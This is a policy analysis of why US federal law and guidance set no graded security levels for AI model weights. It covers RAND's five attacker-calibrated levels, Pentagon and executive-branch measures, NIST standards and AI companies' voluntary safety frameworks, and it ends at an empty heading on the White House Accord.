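# Why US federal policy has no graded security levels for AI model weights

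## Model weights, attackers and the five security levels

Once trained, a modern AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model without the company that built it, so criminals and foreign governments have reason to steal the weights of the most capable models. A graded security scheme would define several levels of protection and assign each model or developer to one of them. As of October 2026, no federal law or guidance in the United States sets such levels for AI developers in general.

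*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit policy research organization RAND, proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop. Possible reasons the federal government has not adopted these levels, or anything like them, include companies' voluntary commitments, the shift toward deregulation in 2025, agencies' lack of authority or staff, industry objections, fear of rules that work like classification, and the immaturity of the levels themselves. To judge these explanations, it helps to know what the levels are and what the government could have used instead.

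### Why theft differs from misuse

Most people use an AI model through its developer's service. They send text and get text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A user who wants help with malware has to get past the developer's filters each time, and the developer can log the attempt, refuse it, close the account or quickly tighten the filters.

A thief with the weights faces none of this. According to RAND, the thief would still need only two things: computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Developers reportedly paid far more to train their models, with OpenAI spending $78 million on GPT-4 and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. A developer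 also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND knew of one irreversible leak, arguably two, involving a model that was among the most capable of its time, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Theft and misuse can overlap. A customer can query a model a huge number of times through the ordinary service and use the answers to train an imitation or work out some of the weights. RAND lists both methods among the ways to steal a model, so developers have to defend the weights partly at the service itself. The scheme does not cover models that a developer has chosen to publish, since protecting one copy is useless when the weights are public.

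The large size of model weights also helps the defender. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time, can take up a terabyte or more, which is far too much for an engineer to memorize, as they could the model's architecture.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each definition describes an operation by its people, time, money and starting position. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions in full.

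| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; or an insider's own access | SL3 |
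| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

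The classes describe operations rather than actors. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of targets ever face an OC5 operation. Assessing the threat to a given model therefore requires judging how much a foreign state would spend to get it, not just whether that state would like to have it.

RAND's definitions give weaker assurances at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. RAND uses the same verb up to SL4, but an SL4 system need only thwart most standard state operations. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

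### From attack methods to security measures

To decide what each level should contain, RAND's team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as unpatched software, guessed passwords and an employee who clicks on a malicious link. Others have little to do with hacking, including bribery, extortion, job candidates trained and planted by an intelligence service, faint electromagnetic signals from equipment, armed break-ins and military takeover. Some of the exotic-sounding methods are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

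Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. The team assigned each measure against a vector to the lowest security level whose matching attacker scored above 1. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 through OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company needed to defend against them only if it was worried about states as well as criminals. The team adjusted the result over several rounds of expert comment, because measures interact and any one of them may fail.

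The levels differ widely in how the weights are stored and how people can access them. At SL2 the developer encrypts the weights and keeps them on servers, never on laptops, but the whole relevant development team may have access. At SL3 even authorized staff cannot read the file directly. They work through an interface that makes copying hard, on a machine that releases data only very slowly, or in a room with no outside connection and no electronic devices going in or out. RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the slow-output machine, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make copies. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for production use, and nobody goes near them unsupervised.

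The levels also differ in how they treat insiders. SL2 does not account for them, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds background checks for all employees and a new screening every six months for those with access to the weights. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive classified information. The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

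RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. It also did not specify which models need which level. A government that wanted to use the scheme would have to decide for itself which model capabilities would require a developer to meet SL3 or SL4.

### Four ways to grade one model

RAND's levels grade a system's security by which attackers it must stop. Federal practice mostly grades in other ways, and a hypothetical model illustrates the difference. Suppose a company has used 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a one-terabyte language model. It has found that the model can break into ordinary corporate networks about as well as a good professional. The company sells access online and has no government contracts.

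Under an attacker-calibrated rule, the security level required for the same model depends on who the regulator expects to try to steal it. If the likely thief is a criminal syndicate, the company must meet SL3. One of RAND's options for SL3 is to cap the data that can leave the machine holding the weights, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to leak. But a thief can make do with a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises treating the file as at least ten times smaller than it is, which reduces the time to under 29 years. RAND also suggests letting out less than one percent of the weights a year, which at the smaller size means a cap of roughly 114 kilobytes an hour. If the regulator expects a foreign intelligence service instead, the company must meet SL4, with security built into hardware and four independent layers of security.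 If it expects that service to make the theft a top priority, the company must meet SL5, which may not be attainable.

An impact-based rule starts from the harm a breach would do. This is the standard federal method for systems that hold no classified or national security information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards body, set it out in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. An agency rates the harm as low, moderate or high in each of three cases: if information leaked (confidentiality), if someone altered it (integrity), and if it became unavailable (availability). "High" means severe or catastrophic harm, such as loss of life. A system that holds several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each of the three. The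 hypothetical weights might rate high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. In federal practice, the highest of these ratings sets the level for the whole system.

So the model is rated "high" whether the likely thief is a student or an intelligence service. NIST tells agencies to weigh threats alongside the category, but the threat does not change the category. "High" is also the top category, so the scheme cannot distinguish SL4 from SL5, which in RAND's terms is the difference between a $10 million operation and a $1 billion one.

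Requirements can also be written as a list of controls. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) selects three sets from it, one for each impact level. In federal practice, the impact level therefore determines which set applies. For our company, high impact would mean the longest set, which has 370 entries by the unofficial count in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*. These include logging out inactive users and disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. A regulator could instead skip the impact step and give every developer the same list.

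A list of security controls has the great advantage that an auditor can check it, but passing the audit doesn't show which attackers a company could stop. RAND's SL4 benchmark has several dozen items, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, is only one of them. By RAND's reckoning, a company could therefore meet that standard and still be vulnerable to a routine operation by a capable state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) combines a list of controls with a level defined by attackers. It takes its target from RAND and states its requirements as an overlay on SP 800-53.

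The remaining method uses a proxy, an easily measured quantity that roughly tracks danger. For AI, the usual choice is training compute, the number of operations spent on training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, which our hypothetical model would exceed. The company knows its own figure before training starts, so nobody has to argue about attackers or harms. But the threshold determines only who is covered, not what they must do, and it becomes outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after about 13 months a rival could match our model using fewer than 10^26 operations, and the rule would not cover the rival's equally dangerous model.

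### What would bind the company

Whether anyone has to obey a requirement is separate from how it grades models. A statute, which Congress passes and the president signs, could bind our company directly, and a later president could not withdraw it alone. An agency rule also has the force of law, but only where Congress has given the agency the power to make it. The agency normally has to publish a draft and answer comments first, and companies can challenge the final rule in court. Guidance, such as a NIST publication, does not by itself bind private companies.

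A procurement clause binds only firms that accept it to win a government contract, so it doesn't apply to a firm with no government customers, like the one in the example. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can reach companies only through powers those agencies already have. It lasts until a president revokes it.

These forms overlap. FIPS 199 is mandatory for federal agencies, while private companies that run critical infrastructure "may consider" it. Another NIST document, SP 800-171, lists security requirements for sensitive but unclassified government information on outside companies' systems. It is guidance on its own, but defense contractors have to follow it because their contracts require it. Security levels could likewise start as voluntary guidance and become binding later, when a contract or statute requires them.

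### Tests for an explanation

Federal policy had no graded security levels for model weights under President Biden and still had none after President Trump took office in January 2025. A cause that began in 2025 cannot explain the earlier absence, though that absence is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final version in 2024, which left the Biden administration only months to act on it, and federal rules are seldom written that fast.

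An explanation of why there are no binding security rules may not explain why there are no graded levels. Hostility to regulation might keep Congress from passing a statute, but it does much less to explain why no agency has published a set of levels as non-binding guidance. A government could also impose binding security rules on every frontier developer without defining any levels.

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 orders a security framework for AI acquired by the Department of Defense. The absence of graded security levels therefore can't be explained by a federal refusal to write security requirements for AI under any circumstances. The government may still be willing to write them only as a customer, not as a regulator.

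## What federal law and guidance now require

Several federal measures deal with the security of AI models. One of them, Section 1513 of the annual defense authorization act, comes close to a graded scheme for weights. The act, which sets Pentagon policy, became law in December 2025. It also contains Section 1512, on the Pentagon's own AI security policy, and Section 6601, on guidance against theft by foreign states. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to powerful models. Three days later he signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. NIST's older standards for federal computer systems remain in force.

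| Instrument | Covers weights? | Binds whom? | Sets levels? | Ties levels to attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Yes, by name | The Pentagon now; its AI contractors once a purchasing rule exists | Orders graded protection with a top tier, but leaves the levels undefined | Partly: requirements must address the attackers most interested in the best systems |
| Section 1512 | Pentagon AI systems in general | The Pentagon | No | No |
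| Section 6601 | Advanced AI technologies in general | The National Security Agency, which must write the guidance | None announced | Names one kind of attacker, nation-states |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not by name; covers models that developers lend to the government | Federal agencies | One capability threshold, no security levels | No |
| NSPM-11 | Not by name; covers AI systems in general | National security agencies | Calls for a baseline | No |
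| NIST's impact levels and controls | As they would any other information | Federal agencies, and companies whose contracts say so | Low, moderate and high | No, to harm |

None of these binds a developer without federal contracts. The hypothetical company from the last section could keep its weights on an unencrypted laptop without violating any of them. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, but it has no legal force. The Trump administration has withdrawn the main Biden-era measures aimed at private developers.

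### Section 1513 clause by clause

AGORA, a public database of AI laws, reproduces the full text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI that the department acquires. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems, along with staff training and incident reporting. The Secretary must also make contractors follow the framework, by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook, or by a similar step.

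The required level of security depends first on the potential harm. The framework must provide protection "proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks" of someone stealing the technology or tampering with it. A model whose theft would do more damage therefore needs stronger protection, so the scheme is graded in principle. The method resembles NIST's impact-based one, since theft is a loss of confidentiality and tampering is a loss of integrity. But Congress did not specify the number of levels or which models belong in each.

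A later clause requires the secretary to give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest attackers most, and to judge that interest from risk assessments and threat reporting. The requirements on contractors must then address the risk from those attackers. Although the clause is headed "Security levels", Congress treated the attackers as a single group, whereas RAND's OC3, OC4 and OC5 categories separate a criminal syndicate from a foreign intelligence service, and a routine state operation from a top-priority one. Congress also based priority on the attackers' interest rather than on how much they would spend.

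Under the same clause, the most stringent requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, a legal category that includes government systems for intelligence, military command and weapons, and systems that hold classified information. This could be very demanding, since RAND's SL5 is also modeled on the protection of the most sensitive classified information. But the category is broad and "similar to" is imprecise, so the Pentagon could set requirements well below SL5. A contractor that met them would still not know which attackers its systems could stop.

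If the hypothetical company sold its model to the Pentagon, officials would estimate the damage that theft of the weights would cause. They might place a model that hacks about as well as a good professional in the middle of the scale. If intelligence reports then showed a foreign service trying to steal it, they could move it to the top tier. A change in the threat could thus raise the required protection, which it can't do under FIPS 199. In this respect, Section 1513 comes closer to RAND's levels than anything else in federal law.

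Other clauses keep the framework closer to ordinary cybersecurity. As far as feasible, the Pentagon has to draw on NIST's SP 800 publications and build on its existing rules for contractors, including their certification levels. Any extra requirements for the top tier should suit all of the department's software, although they may include parts meant only for highly capable AI. One of RAND's options for SL3, a cap on how fast data can leave a machine, would probably have to be one of those AI-specific parts, because it works only when the file is as large as a set of weights and would do much less for a small program.

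Congress also required the contract requirements to fit what each company does, whether it develops, deploys, stores or hosts a model. The secretary must weigh the security they bring against how much they would slow AI development and deployment. Companies that dislike a strict tier could use this balancing test to argue for a weaker one, but it doesn't obviously let the Pentagon drop the top tier. The duty to create that tier is in the part of the section about the framework, while the balancing test is in the part about contracts. On a plain reading, the test affects how the Pentagon applies the framework to companies, and the framework needs a top tier either way.

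### Which weights the section reaches

Section 1513 covers an AI system only if the Department of Defense acquires it. The definition then extends to everything involved in developing and deploying the system, including its source code, training data, algorithms and model weights. If a company sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to the public, stronger protection for those weights would help all its customers. A more capable model the company keeps for internal use, even if thieves wanted it most, would fall outside the section until the Pentagon acquired it.

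The Pentagon buys from many of the leading developers. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) cites contracts worth up to $200 million each that the department announced with four frontier AI companies in 2025, and new agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, in May 2026. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its models, was not among the eight. A purchasing rule applies only to companies the Pentagon buys from, so a developer that loses its contracts in a dispute could eventually be free of the security requirements, however valuable its weights are.

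Elsewhere in the same act, Congress wrote a rule itself instead of ordering a framework. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the secretary grants a waiver. A ban on named suppliers is much easier to write into a statute than a set of security levels, which may be why Congress left the levels to the Pentagon.

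### Progress since the law passed

The law firm briefing *CMMC for AI?*, from Crowell & Moring, points out that Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rule. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the secretary owed the congressional defense committees a progress update. Neither the update nor a proposed DFARS rule appears to have become public by mid-November 2026. The Pentagon may still have delivered the update, because the law does not require publication.

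Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that some provisions of the act take effect only after agencies amend their purchasing rules, which can take two to four years or longer. A two-to-four-year wait would put a rule for Section 1513 between late 2027 and late 2029. Crowell & Moring compare the section with the Pentagon's certification program for contractors, which began as a provision of the act for fiscal year 2020 and took years to finalize. Until a rule or similar measure exists, Section 1513 places duties only on the Secretary of Defense, not on the companies that hold the weights.

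The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 could change Section 1513. Congress passes such an act almost every year and now commonly uses it to legislate on AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compared the House and Senate drafts for 2027 in July and found that the House text was friendlier to industry and the Senate text contained more reporting requirements for the Pentagon. The House draft would also create a team to work through the backlog of DFARS rules, which might bring a rule under Section 1513 sooner.

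The House and Senate had not agreed on a final text by mid-November. Senator Tim Kaine expects them to settle it along with defense spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers and the parties far apart on the budget. For now, Section 1513 remains as Congress passed it.

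A separate Senate bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers' security. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on September 29, 2026. It would apply to companies that hold Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to report their staff vetting, access controls and measures against the theft of weights, as well as any known or suspected breach, according to The Vanguard USA. They would have to recertify this information at least every 90 days and report any acute national security risk within 72 hours. The bill pairs these duties with voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would require companies to disclose weak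 protection, but it sets no minimum level of security.

### Guidance and help against foreign theft

Section 6601 of the 2026 act has the clearest focus on attackers. It requires the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by nation-states, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The guidance could reach developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon, but they would be free to ignore it. "Nation-states" is also a broad category, so the NSA would still have to choose between RAND's SL4 and SL5, unless it gave advice without specifying a level.

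The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop guidance with "baseline AI security practices" for the national security agencies. A baseline that every system must meet could be the lowest level of a graded scheme, but NSPM-11 does not require any higher levels. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so any security levels in the annex would be secret.

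Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. For privately held models, the memorandum relies on partnerships with "willing" companies. Agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, test a company's defenses, strengthen its data centers and support security research that companies can't do alone. The memorandum also mentions malicious distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train an imitation. Some of this help could matter a great deal at SL4 and SL5, where a company faces foreign intelligence services and otherwise has only its own information about them. But companies can decline the help, and those that accept it do not have to reach any particular security level.

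Section 1512 applies to the Pentagon itself. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarizes it as a department-wide policy on AI security, with a report due on August 31, 2026. According to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026), the report must cover current practices, gaps and commercial security tools, and recommend any extra powers or resources the department needs. Those recommendations could include more authority over suppliers, but the section creates no security levels for suppliers.

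NIST's impact levels are the only levels that any of these instruments already defines, and they apply to private developers only if a contract or another law requires it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, the agencies also had to build a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies that make such models.

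Under the order, the hypothetical company could ask the government whether its next model is covered. The NSA director decides, after consulting CISA's director and several other officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organizations that get a model before its wider release. The company and the government would choose those partners together, aiming to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers get similar tools. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed the government 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

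The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These protections cover only the government's access to the model, not the company's own servers, where the original weights remain before, during and after the 30 days. The designation also gives the developer no new duty to protect those weights, even if the NSA director finds that the model is exceptionally capable of hacking.

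Even for models that developers share, the order names no standard for judging whether the government's protections are "appropriate". It also doesn't specify whether access means a copy of the weights. Wilson Sonsini reads it as giving the government a pre-release copy. If so, spies would have a second place to steal the weights from. If officials only send questions to a model on the company's servers, the weights stay there, and the protections mainly concern test results and trade secrets. RAND's measures would therefore matter little to the government unless it held a copy.

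A clause in the order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. The clause doesn't ban mandatory security levels, which could require a company to encrypt its weights and restrict staff access without making it wait for permission to develop or release a model. It also wouldn't stop an agency from publishing voluntary levels. The clause therefore can't explain by itself why no such levels exist, although it shows how reluctant the administration was to bind developers.

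Some critics think the framework is not voluntary in practice. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls once Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, and that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that every developer that might refuse to cooperate now faces the threat of such controls.

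That may be right about releases, but the episode has little to do with stolen weights. The concern was that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, and the government responded by restricting who could use it. The government showed that it could bind a frontier developer within hours, but none of the reported terms set a standard for storing the weights.

### What the unpublished framework leaves open

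The White House says it finished the voluntary framework on time, but the framework was still not public on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The test for a covered model is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It also notes that there are no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody outside the process can tell how secure a trusted partner has to be.

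According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the same hands-off approach. This omission is a serious gap if the aim is to learn what the most capable models can do, because an open model may be as good at hacking as a closed one. The omission makes no difference to theft, since the weights are already public.

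OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting cited by Campus Technology. On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also asked how officials would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide, and how a developer could appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls as a way to keep some things secret and publish the rest. For decades the government published the thresholds for encryption and computing hardware so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified.

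The same split would work for security levels. RAND has already published its levels in detail, and a government could adopt them while keeping secret its estimate of which foreign services want a particular model. The unpublished framework may already include a condition that participating companies protect their weights in some specified way, though the order does not call for one and no public account mentions one. Any such condition would apply only to companies that choose to take part, and other developers would have no way to learn what it is.

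## Reliance on voluntary commitments

AI companies have been promising to protect their model weights since 2023, and officials may have accepted those promises in place of a rule. Voluntary commitments reduce pressure on the government, because officials can respond to worries about theft by pointing to what the companies have agreed to do. These commitments also leave each company to decide how much protection is enough. The government does not need to define security levels if nobody outside a company has to judge its security.

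### What the companies promised in 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from several leading AI companies, one of which concerned model weights. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

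The commitment on model weights required a company's insider-threat program to be consistent with the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded its secrets badly could guard its weights badly too and still keep the promise. It named no attackers other than insiders. It also covered only models more powerful than any released at the time, which left out the weights of GPT-4 and Claude 2. WilmerHale's briefing *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) found the commitment to test models for dangerous abilities similarly loose, because it specified no common tests or benchmarks.

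Officials already knew foreign states might try to steal models. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, cites warnings about China from the head of the NSA and the US cyberspace ambassador. A White House adviser had also said the government was briefing AI companies on cybersecurity. But RAND had not yet published its final security levels, so the White House had no ready-made scale to include in the commitments.

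The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### How companies grade their own security

Companies then began to write safety frameworks, policies that link what a model can do to the protections the company will apply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

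Google DeepMind builds its framework on RAND's levels. The first version, in May 2024, had its own numbered scale and marked one step as roughly equivalent to a RAND level. The February 2025 version recommended a security level for each dangerous capability the company tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (Google DeepMind, 2026), each numbered level generally matches RAND's level of the same number. The company adopts RAND's goals for each level but not the list of concrete measures, which it expects to change a great deal.

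Google DeepMind has also added a level called SL2+, which takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds defenses against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. These include background checks, teams that look for insider risks, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. Google DeepMind recommends SL2+ for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks, even though it accepts that well-resourced states might want them. It reasons that defenders could use AI too and society could adapt after a theft, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. RAND's scheme calls for SL4 against routine operations by capable states. Google DeepMind therefore uses a scale based on attackers but chooses a level partly by weighing the harm from a theft against the harm to innovation.

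Anthropic uses its own label, ASL-3, for its main set of protections. An earlier version of its policy judged ASL-3 security by whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers". Anthropic (2026) listed measures for it that included multi-person approval for access to the weights, access that expires, and fake weights as bait for intruders. In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That judgment may be fair, but the exclusion means that ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3, which covers insider threats, despite the similar labels.

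In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The July update, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps this separation. The two companies define their capability thresholds differently, so the rows below match only roughly.

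| What the model can do | Google DeepMind recommends | Anthropic plans for itself | Anthropic recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | SL2+ | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace rare experts in designing new ones | No separate level | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Give serious help with major cyberattacks | SL2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
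| Do the work of the company's own AI researchers | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | Research into stronger security, with no level promised | Roughly SL4 |

The hypothetical company from the first section has a model that breaks into corporate networks about as well as a good professional. If that counts as serious help with major attacks, the company would aim for SL2+ under Google DeepMind's policy. Under Anthropic's policy, the model's hacking ability would not trigger any particular security level. The company could adopt either policy or write its own.

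### Who checks

Google DeepMind relies mainly on its own governance bodies to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though its security also undergoes penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the move to SL2+ but finds the new governance section thin and the outside accountability limited.

Anthropic provides for more outside scrutiny, though with conditions. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must get an outside review when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not the results, so it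 could confirm that every report was written on time without finding out whether a criminal syndicate could steal the weights.

OpenAI, Meta and xAI also have frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) that all five companies' frameworks had "weak teeth". It found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear authority to make decisions.

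SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, produced a more detailed assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

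In the study, risk treatment covers protection against theft, safeguards against misuse, and other evidence of safety. The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, but this doesn't measure weight security alone. The findings on oversight apply more directly, because the value of a promise about weights depends on how well it can be checked. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases like "as appropriate" for important decisions, and several measured their own risk against their competitors'.

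Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a low mark doesn't show that a company's weights are easy to steal. A company may do much more than it promises, and one that fears being held to its promises has a reason to make few. The study also predates the 2026 versions of the Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies. But it does show that an official relying on the documents alone would have had trouble predicting what a company would do, or telling afterwards whether it had kept its word.

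### Why companies hesitate to buy high security alone

Strong security slows research and costs money, and one company's spending does little to protect the public if a thief can steal a similar model elsewhere. Suppose five companies hold equally capable models, and each has a 20 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 67 percent. If one company pays for security that cuts its own risk to 2 percent, the overall chance falls only to about 60 percent. If all five do so, it falls to about 10 percent. In practice, a determined thief would probably target the other four companies instead, so the gain from one company acting alone might be even smaller.

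Google DeepMind expects its recommended security levels to have limited social value unless the entire field applies them. It recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". It can also accept a lower level than it recommends if its security at least matches what others apply to similar models. If several companies reasoned this way, each could cite the others' weak security to justify keeping its own.

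Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It writes of its recommendations for the industry, which include SL4, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

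Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If every competitor close to building a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match their efforts and delay its own work if necessary. It will also hold itself to something like the industry standard if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead. The second promise addresses a weakness in the collective argument, which assumes that thieves can find an equally good model elsewhere. A company with a clear lead holds weights that nobody else has, so protecting them would make a real difference even if every rival were careless.

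Companies also have commercial reasons to protect their weights, because a thief could sell cheap copies of a model that was expensive to train. This should lead any sensible company to adopt security some way up RAND's scale. Companies have less reason to pay for defenses against a foreign intelligence service that would use the model in secret, since much of the harm would fall on other people.

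If SL4 is worth having only when every developer has it, the obvious way to get it is a rule that binds them all. Anthropic itself thinks the best approach is probably for outside bodies to oversee all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. The companies' own policies therefore undercut the idea that voluntary promises can replace a rule at the highest security levels.

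### The White House Accord

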